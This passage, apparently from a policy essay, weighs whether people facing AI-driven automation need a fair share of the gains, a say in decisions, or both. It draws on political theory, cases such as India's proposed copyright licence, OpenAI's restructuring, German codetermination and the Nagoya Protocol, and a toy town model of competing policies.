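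Elites have had other reasons to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, but add that this cost the elite less because it had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) mentions a theory that rulers share power so that citizens will fight foreign attackers. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) suggests that elites make other people's property secure so that they will invest. Of these reasons, only changed attitudes don't depend on the elite needing other people. An elite with automated armies and plenty of its own capital would have less use for soldiers or investors.

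### Whether the vote would still bind

People in democracies already have the vote, so the bottom row of the table doesn't describe their position exactly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that AI systems may come to control much of the economy, but says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They argue that it is hard to exclude people once parties have formed. But their own historical account includes a counterexample in France, which gave all men the vote in 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Their later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, points out that the rich have a reason to oppose democracy because the poor tax them more heavily under it.

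Something therefore has to deter those in power from taking votes away. If that is mainly the fear of strikes and riots, votes won't last long after people lose the ability to strike and riot, but they could last much longer if habit, law and the loyalty of officials also protect them. We can't use the model to decide between these explanations, because it assumes the answer.

Even a secure vote doesn't determine how large people's share will be. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) compares three democracies in 2019. Before taxes and benefits, the Gini coefficient was 0.505 in the United States, 0.508 in the United Kingdom and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and benefits, the figures were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. The starting figures may be misleadingly close, because pensioners with almost no market income raise them and countries organise pensions differently. But the final figures still differ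 a great deal among countries where everyone can vote.

### When the powerful no longer need people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could remove the incentive for states and companies to care about ordinary people. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff and then replace more and more senior employees, until a few firms have no human staff. Wealth and power would then depend on capital, natural resources and control over AI. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare a state in this position to one that lives on oil and suffers from what economists call the "resource curse".

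In the model, AI could reduce *q* by making strikes pointless. It could also make revolt less rewarding. If the company could lock residents out of the system they had seized, so that each got only 0.5 a year from it, revolt would be worth 5 instead of 50. A single payment of 5 would then prevent it, and the company would never have to grant a vote.

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on a personal blog, says nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike, whereas assembly-line workers can sabotage the machines. But being needed isn't enough to give people much power in practice. Medieval peasants grew all the food, yet they were too poor and scattered to make much use of the power this gave them.

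Technology has both concentrated and spread power before. A chapter on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse* recounts that bronze was so scarce that only a small class of warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine think that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a while, but that incentives have the deeper influence in the long run. They therefore want people to build AI that keeps ordinary workers useful and to strengthen democratic institutions.

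The resource curse is a weaker precedent than it seems. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI models, says that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens for decades while giving them little say. A government can evidently go on paying people who have little power over it. But those governments have also had reason to fear unrest, so their example doesn't show what would happen without that fear.

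People without jobs can also cause trouble for a government. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers who lose out to new technology drift towards populist parties even when the state compensates them. Whatever the reason, politicians still need these workers' votes.

But politicians may have less freedom to respond. If states depended on taxes from AI companies, those companies would gain leverage over public revenue, according to Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain*. The town's council could then have full formal authority over the company and still be afraid to use it.

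### Spreading capital before people need it

If people's bargaining power is going to decline, they should probably use it while they have it. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning make roughly this case for spreading productive capital early. They contrast a future in which people already own a stake in AI, and have the skills and equipment to use it, with one in which most people live on a basic income and hope nobody reduces it. By the time governments try to redistribute wealth, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid being taxed.

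Their best-known precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans instead of only compensating them. They also cite Norway, whose government asserted its rights over North Sea oil when ExxonMobil's Esso began tapping it. Norway now taxes oil at 78 percent and puts the money in a national fund. In both cases, the government could act before those who benefited from inaction became too strong to resist, and the public was still economically important.

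Huang and Manning do think basic income would help if it came early enough for people to invest in themselves. But they doubt that governments will be willing to introduce it before labour markets collapse, and by then the people who need it will have little bargaining power. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a related difficulty. People usually have to force the powerful into a social contract, and the public hasn't yet decided what it wants from AI, so the best time to act may come before most people see any need to.

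Owning a share of the surplus has a practical advantage over a fixed payment, because the income grows with the surplus. Suppose the town's surplus doubles to 2,000. A payment of 8 falls from 0.8 percent of the surplus to 0.4 percent, and somebody has to agree to raise it. A resident who owned a right to 0.8 percent would automatically receive 16. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise notes that payments from universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income, need no separate indexing.

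Residents can also lose their ownership by selling it. The 40 who had rent due on Friday might sell their shares before then, perhaps to the 60 who could afford to wait. A ban on selling would prevent this, but residents would need enough political power to keep the ban in place.

### How much control each arrangement gives

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers a world in which AI and robots could do nearly all the work, and ranks the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital. The table follows that order and adds an obvious way each arrangement could fail.

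| Arrangement | What people control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The rich stop giving |
| Basic income | Votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms | Politicians cut it, or firms move abroad |
| State investment fund | The same votes, plus the state's votes as a shareholder | Officials keep the income or misuse the votes |
| Personal capital | Their own shares, which may carry votes | People sell, or a government seizes the shares |
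| Personal capital with kill switches | Their own equipment, which they can shut down or even destroy | People misuse the switches, or never dare to use them |

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic state fund could give citizens more influence than scattered private shares would. In the town, a fund with 80 percent of the votes could replace the company's directors, while a resident with 0.8 percent could do very little alone.

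Kill switches sound far-fetched, and Trammell and Ho offer them mainly to show what the argument implies. They would work like a strike. Suppose each resident owns a switch for one-hundredth of the system, and each hundredth yields a surplus of 10 a year. If the company pays her 8, shutting down her part would cost her 8 and the company 2. If the company cut her payment to 2, she would lose only 2 by shutting it down, and the company would lose 8. Her threat therefore gets stronger as the division gets less fair. But if her hundredth ran the hospital's ventilators, she would also have power over patients who had done nothing to her.

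*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a milder option, giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power that only that citizen could activate or lease out. People could then withhold computing power much as workers now withhold labour, without destroying anything. This would protect them only as long as whoever ran the data centres couldn't bypass the keys.

Trammell and Ho also give a reason to think control matters less than this ordering suggests. Rich countries make large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, although their work has little market value. People pay taxes partly because everyone else supports a legal system that punishes those who don't. Perhaps a society of robot owners could support everyone else in the same way for as long as that society lasted.

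This is good evidence that people can keep a share without working, but weaker evidence that they could keep one without a say. The elderly and most disabled people can vote, and most taxpayers expect to grow old. Foreign aid is a closer test, because its recipients can't vote in the countries that pay for it. Rich countries as a group give well under 1 percent of their national income, and the United States made deep cuts in 2025. So people without a say sometimes get help, but it is small and donors can withdraw it quickly.

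### Whether money can buy independence

The causation may also run the other way, from having a fair share to having a say. According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu argues in his new book on liberal democracy that shared prosperity was the "glue" that held the system together. If so, a society that lets most people's incomes fall may also fail to keep its elections working properly.

For individuals, the best-known version of this idea concerns basic income. In *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit argues that a secure income would help protect employees from domination, because they could afford to leave. The income has to be unconditional, since if an official could withdraw it at will, they would have to please the official instead of the employer. The power to refuse is even more central for the philosopher Karl Widerquist, who describes freedom as "the power to say no" in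 *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013). He argues that people who own nothing have to serve those who own something, and that an income large enough to live on lets them decline.

Suppose a data labeller's work earns a platform $6 an hour after all costs except her pay, and she accepts $2 an hour because she needs to eat. If she had a basic income that covered food and rent, she might refuse anything below $4. The platform would still make $2 an hour from her work, so it would have a reason to agree. Her share of society's income would then have given her some say over her terms of work.

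Vrousalis doubts that this would normally be enough to end exploitation. Like the neighbour in his example of the two plots, the labeller on $4 could have refused, but she might still be working on terms that reflect how much more the platform owns.

Another doubt is how workers would win such an income. Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk argue in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018) that a basic income generous enough to free workers would threaten employers, so workers could win it only if they were well organised and already had much of the power it was supposed to give them. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes basic income as a substitute for political power, but less of one where voters already have enough power to pass it.

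The legal scholar Ava Liu objects that a basic income leaves decisions about automation with the same people as before. Her *Beyond Redistribution* argues that it could even encourage firms to automate more aggressively, because the state would compensate the workers they displaced. She prefers strong unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries, which would give workers a say in how firms use the technology. She also notes that the fund Sam Altman proposed would pay only about $13,500 a year after ten years. Few people could afford to turn down unwanted work on that income.

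All these arguments depend on somebody wanting the worker's labour. Suppose an AI system becomes able to label data for $1 an hour. The platform will now offer the labeller no more than $1, however much she has to live on without the job. Her basic income still lets her turn down a bad job, which is an important benefit. But the platform loses nothing when she refuses, so refusing no longer improves her terms. Wright's exploited workers had some power because their employers depended on their effort, and a basic income can't restore that dependence.

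Being a customer may not give her any power over the company either. Suppose the company in the town pays 800 in tax, the council gives the money to residents, and they spend all of it on the company's products, which cost 500 to make. The company gets its 800 back but is 500 worse off than if it had made no products and paid no tax. It would therefore welcome a boycott if it could also stop paying the tax, which depends on whether the council can still collect it.

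## What existing rules give: payment, a say, or both

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI, which can mean giving people a share of the gains, a say in decisions, or neither. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings. Democratising *use* lets more people use AI systems, and democratising *development* lets more people help build them. Democratising *profits* spreads the money that AI companies make. Democratising *governance* gives the people affected some influence over how companies and governments use, develop and share AI.

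Letting more people use AI doesn't resolve the complaint about shares, which is mostly about profits, or the complaint about control, which is about governance. Stability AI promised that its image generator would "empower billions of people" to make art, but using it gives people no share of the company's revenue and no vote on its policies.

The four goals can also conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs can be used to find toxins, so voters might want only licensed researchers to use it. That would restrict use, although everyone could still benefit from the medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance priority. They argue that spreading use, development or profits is desirable only if it fits the interests and values of the people affected, which democratic processes can help identify. This argument is persuasive about use but less so about profits, because the 60 in the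 voting town took money from the 40 through a democratic vote.

Lawmakers and regulators have already combined payment and control in different ways, and their choices give some evidence about whether one can substitute for the other.

### Training data in India and the EU

In April 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) asked a committee of eight to consider how copyright law should treat generative AI. The committee's working paper, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), came out in December. A majority of its members recommended a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Creators would have a legal right to royalties but could not withhold their work from AI training.

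Developers would pay only once they commercialised their systems, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and the courts could review them. A single national body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, which would pay the copyright owners.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take what is yours unless you agree on a price, while a liability rule lets them take it without asking if they pay an amount that someone else sets. India's committee proposed a liability rule for training data. A novelist would get a royalty but couldn't stop an AI company from using her book, even if she objected to AI altogether.

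The committee had considered an exception for text and data mining with a right to opt out, which is roughly the European approach. It rejected such exceptions for commercial training because they would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". Its concern was that creators would lose the power to get paid, rather than the power to refuse.

Creators did want a say in how their work is used. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American group that represents creators, welcomed India's attempt to deal with unauthorised use but opposed the compulsory licence. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, objected in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that creators would "lose autonomy over their content", with no way to opt in or out. It also pointed out that many programmers give their code away on condition that others share what they build with it. A royalty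 doesn't replace that condition, because these programmers weren't asking for money.

An opt-out might not have satisfied creators either. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, Spain drafted a similar scheme that did let creators opt out, and it failed after a severe backlash. *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, notes that creators in India had favoured voluntary licensing, while technology companies wanted a free exception. These responses come mostly from organisations, and a group that wants higher fees has a reason to demand a veto, whatever its members think about autonomy, because a veto gives it bargaining power.

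Some existing rules also let people use creators' work without permission, as long as they pay. In the United States, once a songwriter has released a recording of a song, anyone may record a cover version by paying a fixed royalty. Few people would say that this subordinates songwriters. Creators can answer that a cover version doesn't usually put the songwriter out of work, whereas an AI system might. That difference is real, but it is as much a reason to worry about income as about control.

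The Indian licence might not secure a fair share either. BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* warns that authors whose field has no working copyright society might receive nothing. It adds that publishers, producers and record labels own most of the valuable copyrights, so much of the money might never reach the people who made the works. The amounts could also be small. If developers earned $1 billion from their systems and the rate were 2 percent, the fund would hold $20 million, or $10 each for two million creators.

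The EU does the reverse of India's proposal, giving copyright owners a say but no right to payment. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Article 3 has no opt-out, but it covers only research organisations and cultural institutions doing scientific research. The AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

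The directive provides no payment. An author can reserve her rights and then offer a licence, but each author in the earlier example of a million books could have charged only about $1. So the right to refuse may bring a substantial payment to large owners, such as a newspaper with a large archive, and almost nothing to the individual authors who are most likely to need it.

Opting out is also difficult. An author can put a notice on her own website but not on a stranger's site that has copied her work, and a notice posted today doesn't remove her book from a model that a company trained last year. If she does nothing, the law treats her as having no objection. An opt-out therefore gives her less say than a rule that companies must ask first.

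Creators in India currently have less than either scheme would give them. On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while ANI's copyright case continues. ANI wants both 20 million rupees in damages and a permanent ban on the use of its work. According to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling*, Justice Amit Bansal found for the purposes of this interim order that training was "fair dealing" for private use, because only the model had access to the stored articles. He also thought developing a language model would be uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. A single compulsory licence would avoid that problem. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasts the judge's reasoning with the committee's plan.

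| | Payment for training | Power to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India's proposed licence | A royalty once the developer commercialises its system | None |
| EU rule for commercial training | Whatever the owner can negotiate | Yes, if the owner opts out |
| Delhi High Court's interim view of ANI's case | None | Only by technical means |

The last entry refers to ANI's ability to block OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. OpenAI also voluntarily put ANI on a blocklist in October 2024, according to Mondaq's *ANI Media v. OpenAI*. ANI may therefore get what it wants in practice, but partly because OpenAI chose to give it. Pettit objects to this kind of dependence on goodwill.

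The court left open whether its reasoning would extend to music, film or literature. ANI has challenged the order, and in September the court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The licence is still a proposal. The committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026 but hadn't prepared one by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

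### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit's control but left it with shares in the business, in effect giving it payment without a say.

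In an open letter of April 2025, *Not For Private Gain*, former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars objected that the nonprofit needed control to carry out its mission, and that money couldn't replace that control. A very rich foundation can pay for vaccines and safety research, but it can't stop a company it doesn't control from releasing a dangerous model. This is a good argument that money can't do everything control can, but the letter defended the nonprofit's control as a way to protect everyone else, not as something owed to the nonprofit for its own sake.

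The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to challenge the plan. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, and the restructuring went ahead that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists keeping the nonprofit in control and treating it fairly in financial terms as separate aims of the review, so the regulator did not accept a good price as a substitute for control.

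The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received both payment and a say. It got about 26 percent of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27 percent, as Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, not from the size of its stake. Class N carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation can also remove directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell material assets.

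In safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not what shareholders would earn. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director.

The Foundation may not use these powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told reporters that its control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never shown any sign of imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests.

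The conditions give some support to his view. They allow most of the Foundation's directors to also sit on the company's board, and require only two who don't, including the chair of the safety committee. OpenAI has until late October 2026 to meet that requirement. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, but they would still be supervising themselves.

Weissman's history is open to dispute, though. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The nonprofit did try to use its power, but it failed because the business depended on people whom the board couldn't order to stay. Investors and suppliers can have similar leverage without votes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed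 to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft.

The Foundation can also give its control away. Its board decides whether to keep the Class N shares, but must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The notice would give the attorney general time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

The restructuring secures less for everyone outside OpenAI than it does for the Foundation. The Foundation pledged $25 billion for work on health and on protection against AI's risks. Divided equally, that would be about $3 for each person alive. The Foundation will choose projects to fund instead of paying people directly, and nobody has a right to any particular payment, though well-chosen projects could be worth far more than $3 a person.

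Nobody outside the two boards has a vote either. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". But only Delaware voters elect her, just as only Californians elect California's attorney general. The Delaware attorney general is supposed to protect the interest that a person in Lagos has in OpenAI's decisions, but that person has no way to replace her. Pettit would presumably ask what the person in Lagos could do if the attorney general stopped caring about that interest.

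### Automated decisions about workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 mostly gives people a limited say. It covers work in the EU that people get through digital platforms, such as driving, delivery and online tasks. It does not cover a data labeller in Nairobi, even if her employer is in Paris. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Suppose a delivery app cuts a courier's rate from €6 to €5 per delivery. Under Article 11, she can ask for an explanation from a human and then for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply with reasons. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. But if the new rate is low without infringing her rights, the platform can explain the cut and keep paying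 €5.

The rules are stricter when a platform wants to suspend or close a worker's account, a decision that Article 10 requires a human to make. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and must consult those representatives before making major changes. Larger platforms must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. These rules give workers information and a chance to object, which the residents of the paid town lack, but they don't give workers a vote on the criteria.

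The directive sets no rate of pay, but it may raise some people's incomes. It requires states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate direction and control by the platform, unless the platform proves otherwise. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms and that up to 5.5 million of them might be wrongly classed as self-employed. If a court reclassifies a courier as an employee, she can claim whatever minimum wage and paid holiday her country provides. She would be owed that money because of her legal status, not because of a review of any automated decision.

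Since the directive isn't yet fully in force, nobody can measure its effects on pay. German company boards provide better evidence about whether giving workers a say gets them a larger share.

German law has long reserved seats for workers' representatives on the supervisory boards of many companies, which appoint and oversee the managers. This arrangement is known as *codetermination*. Until August 1994, workers held a third of the seats in nearly all stock corporations, whatever their size. A reform that month removed the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Two similar companies could therefore have different boards only because one was incorporated in July and the other in September.

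In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it. Older companies might differ from younger ones anyway, so the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

They found no effect on wages, the distribution of pay within firms, how far workers' pay rose with the firm's success, or labour's share of income. The wage result was the same in firms with more freedom to set their own pay, which suggests that German unions' industry-wide bargaining doesn't explain it. Firms with workers on the board also invested more, if anything, so owners had not cancelled out a gain by investing less.

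This evidence is unusually good because neither the companies nor their workers chose who got board seats based on how well the firm paid. Simple comparisons can mislead. In Norway, workers in firms with employee directors earn more, but Christine Blandhol and colleagues found that this is because such firms tend to be larger and unionised. In Finland, Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 law that gave workers a right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees. They found at most small gains in pay and other measures of job quality.

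So having a say did not bring workers a noticeably larger share in these cases. But their say was small. On the smallest German supervisory boards, which have three members, one member represents workers and two represent shareholders. A representative who is always outvoted can still get workers information and a hearing, but is unlikely to get them a raise. We can't tell from these studies what would happen if workers had a majority, or if the board set wages directly.

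Germany's works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, have a stronger say on some matters. An employer can't introduce technology for monitoring workers' behaviour or performance without the council's agreement, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. This rule would apply to many AI systems. It gives employees something close to a veto over how they are monitored, but not over being replaced.

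The German results are a problem for anyone who supports board seats only as a way to raise pay, though someone like Arneson could still point to the extra investment or other good effects.

### Consent and benefit-sharing under the Nagoya Protocol

For most of the twentieth century, a drug company could collect a plant in one country and develop a medicine from it in another without paying the country it came from. The Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010 as a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires both consent and a share of the gains. Training data is a fairly close parallel, because in both cases a company takes something that many people have maintained over a long time and turns it into a product they couldn't have made themselves.

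Under Article 6 of the Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants to study a country's genetic resources needs the country's prior informed consent, unless the country has decided not to require it. Under Article 5, the company must share the benefits fairly, on terms that both sides agree. The benefits can be royalties or fees, but also joint research, training or access to the results. Articles 6 and 7 also provide for the consent of indigenous and local communities when a company seeks access to their knowledge or to resources over which they have established rights. The Protocol leaves the details to each country's law.

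The Protocol as written should resolve both complaints, but it has produced less money than its supporters hoped. Sarah Laird, Rachel Wynberg and colleagues wrote in *Rethink the expansion of access and benefit sharing* (2020) that such rules had brought few benefits and made much ordinary research harder. A botanist with no commercial plans may need months to get the same permit a drug company needs.

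The payments are small partly because the right to refuse gives little bargaining power when somebody else can supply the same thing. If a useful plant grows in five countries, the company can go to whichever asks for the least. The Protocol doesn't define a fair share apart from what the parties agree.

The Khoi and San peoples of southern Africa knew about the rooibos plant long before there was a rooibos tea industry. South African law requires companies that use such knowledge to share the benefits. In 2019, after nine years of talks, the industry agreed to pay the two peoples 1.5 percent of the price that farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or around $700,000. By then companies had been selling rooibos for more than a century. The Khoi and San could negotiate over payment, but they had no realistic prospect of stopping the trade.

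Refusal has worked better when the other side had no alternative source. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the disease. By 2011, WHO members had agreed on a framework under which manufacturers contribute $28 million a year and promise some of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. The framework is separate from the Nagoya Protocol but rests on the same idea that countries control their own biological resources. Here a say probably did bring a larger share, but withholding the samples also put people elsewhere at risk.

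Consent under the Protocol often belongs to a government, which may not represent the people who live with the resource. Communities can refuse access to their own resources only where national law gives them that right. A ministry might approve a project and receive a fair fee, yet leave the people in the forest without a share of the money or a say in the decision. The United States has ratified neither the Protocol nor the Convention, so it is not bound by them.

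A larger gap in the rules has opened because companies may no longer need the plant itself. Scientists publish genetic sequences in open databases, where researchers can download them without visiting the country of origin or asking anyone there for permission. Many countries argued that this let companies avoid both duties. Applying the consent rule to every download would have been nearly unworkable, since a single project can use thousands of sequences from around the world.

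Governments settled on payment instead. At a meeting in Cali, Colombia, that began in October 2024, they set up a fund to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequences. Larger companies in the relevant industries should contribute 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue, but they don't have to. At least half the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities. The sequences stay open to everyone, so a community that objects to how a company uses one may receive a grant from the fund but can't withhold permission.

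## How public policy might weigh the two

Often a government can't secure both a fair share of AI's gains and a say for its citizens, or can't do so at once. It then needs some rule for deciding which to put first.

Suppose the company in the town would accept any of three policies but would move its system elsewhere if the council asked for more. The surplus is 1,000 under each policy.

| Policy | Payment to each resident | Say over the system | What the company keeps |
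| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | None | 200 |
| B | 4 | A binding vote on the criteria | 600 |
| C | 6 | A right to contest decisions and get them reversed | 400 |

Every policy leaves residents with a complaint. Policy A gives them their fair share but no say, B leaves each of them 4 short, and C leaves each of them 2 short while the company still writes the criteria. The council can use a rule to choose which of the three to accept, but that rule doesn't determine what the company owes. If a thief offers to return either your wallet or your watch, it may be sensible to take the watch, but he still owes you the wallet.

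### A say first

Rawls put his principles of justice in a strict order. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the vote, and the second covers income, wealth and positions. As Rawls (1981) explains in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of another basic liberty. It can't deny a group the vote on the grounds that the group might block policies that are good for growth. The rule holds even if the people who would lose the liberty are the ones who would gain the money. If the rule applies to the town, the council has to pick B even though residents would get twice as much under A, and it would have to do so even if A paid 800.

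A strict ranking spares the council from weighing votes against money. According to *Lexical priority* (2015), Rawls wanted a systematic alternative to the intuitive balancing people usually do when their values conflict. A strict ranking also prevents anyone from bargaining the vote away a little at a time.

But Rawls's rule may not cover the vote in policy B. He kept his list of basic liberties short because he thought a long one would weaken protection of the most important liberties, and he left out any equal right to share in controlling the means of production. An AI system that makes loans looks like a means of production. School places are different, since the town owns the school and citizens elect a council partly to decide such things. So Rawls's rule might give residents a vote on the criteria for school places but not on the criteria for loans.

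The political theorist Rainer Forst (2014), in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification*, reaches a similar ranking without a list of liberties. He observes that philosophers often picture justice as a mother dividing a cake. They argue about the size of the slices, but not about how the cake was made or who plays the mother. Forst thinks power is the first question of justice, because the core issue is who decides who receives what. He says a dictatorship that met everyone's basic needs might be better than a destitute democracy, but it wouldn't be more just.

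Under policy A, the company decides who receives what, like the mother in Forst's example. Policy B may not meet Forst's standard either. If the company fixed the payment at 4 and residents vote only on the criteria, they still have no part in deciding who receives what.

The main objection to giving priority to a say in decisions is that people have to live with the results. Martha Nussbaum, whom Forst quotes, compares defenders of fair procedures to a cook who assures her guests that the pasta must be good because she made it in the best machine on the market. Forst answers that a result is just only if it arises under conditions everyone could accept. He may be right about justice, but the council has other concerns too. Forst also grants that an unjust arrangement can be better in some respects than a just one, which leaves room for a council to choose A when the money matters enough.

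Some critics accept the ranking but think it is too strict. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suspected that Rawls had assumed, without saying so, an ideal citizen who would never give up political activity for material comfort. Rawls replied that he relied only on the idea of citizens as free and equal persons. *The Priority of Liberty* describes a later objection by Robert Taylor, who argues that most of Rawls's reasons support a high priority for liberty, but not an absolute one. On that view, B could be better than A when A pays 8 but worse when A pays 800.

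### Material need first

A vote is little use to someone with nothing to eat. Rawls accepted part of this point. *Types of Justice* (2018) quotes his remark that a principle about meeting basic needs may take priority over the principle of liberty. He also gave liberty priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning that a society has the institutions and wealth to let people exercise their liberties.

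A council that puts payment first will pick A, because A offers the most, at 8. If it puts need first instead, it has to work out how much residents need. If 3 covers food, housing and medicine, all three policies provide enough, and the council can't choose between them on need alone. If residents need 5, B provides too little, and if they need 7, only A provides enough.

The main objection is that rulers have used this argument as an excuse. In *Liberty*, a chapter of a book first published in 1980, the philosopher Henry Shue (2020) discusses what he calls the "trade-off" thesis, that poor countries can probably feed their people only by restricting their freedom. Shue, a leading defender of a right to subsistence, sharply separates his theory from this thesis. He argues that political participation is a basic right for the same reasons that subsistence is.

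Shue calls a right basic if people need it in order to enjoy any other right. He also thinks that someone enjoys a right to a thing only if society guarantees that thing against ordinary threats. A resident who gets 8 because the company is generous has the money, but she doesn't enjoy a right to it. To have a guarantee, she needs some way to make the company or the council keep paying. In his notes to *Basic Rights*, Shue calls the enjoyment of these rights "an all-or-nothing matter", since each depends on all the others.

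That seems too strong. The same notes report Mark Wicclair's objection that people with no guarantee of food could apparently still enjoy a right not to be tortured. One could answer that a starving person might submit to torture in exchange for a meal, but this shows only that hunger puts her other rights at risk, not that she has no use for them in the meantime.

The version of the town in which an independent trust pays everyone 8 forever is also a problem for Shue, because residents seem to have a guaranteed income without any say. A defender could reply that the income is guaranteed only if residents can sue the trustees, which gives them a small say over the money. But they still have no say over school places, so their income can be secure even though they lack most of what Shue means by participation.

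### A minimum of each

Even if subsistence and participation are both basic rights, a council still has to decide how much of each is enough. It could set a minimum for each and reject any policy that falls below either. If the minimums were a payment of 5 and a right to contest, only C would pass, because A gives no say and B pays only 4.

This rule protects people from going without either good, and the council doesn't need to know how much money a vote is worth. The rule may also seem modest. *Henry Shue on Basic Rights* answers critics who think basic rights demand too much by describing them as the minimal threshold for human dignity.

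However, the result depends on where the council sets the minimums. If it lowers the minimum payment to 4, both B and C pass, so it needs another rule to choose between them. If it raises the minimum payment to 7, or requires a vote while keeping the minimum payment at 5, no policy passes. Strict minimums also give odd results near the cutoff. A policy that paid 4.9 and gave residents a vote would fail, while one that paid 5 and gave them an appeal would pass, even if every resident preferred the first.

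Forst has a different objection to theories about having "enough". He thinks it is reasonable to ask only whether people have enough, unless others have already taken advantage of them. C pays more than the minimum but still leaves each resident 2 short of a fair share, and the company can't answer that complaint by saying that 6 is enough.

### Trading one for the other

Let *v* be the value of a binding vote to a resident, measured in units of payment. Suppose a right to contest is worth 0.6*v*, because it lets residents correct particular decisions but not change the criteria. A is then worth 8, B is worth 4 + *v*, and C is worth 6 + 0.6*v*.

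C ranks above A when *v* is above about 3.3, because 0.6*v* is then more than the 2 units of payment that residents give up. B ranks above C when *v* is above 5, because the other 0.4*v* is then worth more than another 2 units.

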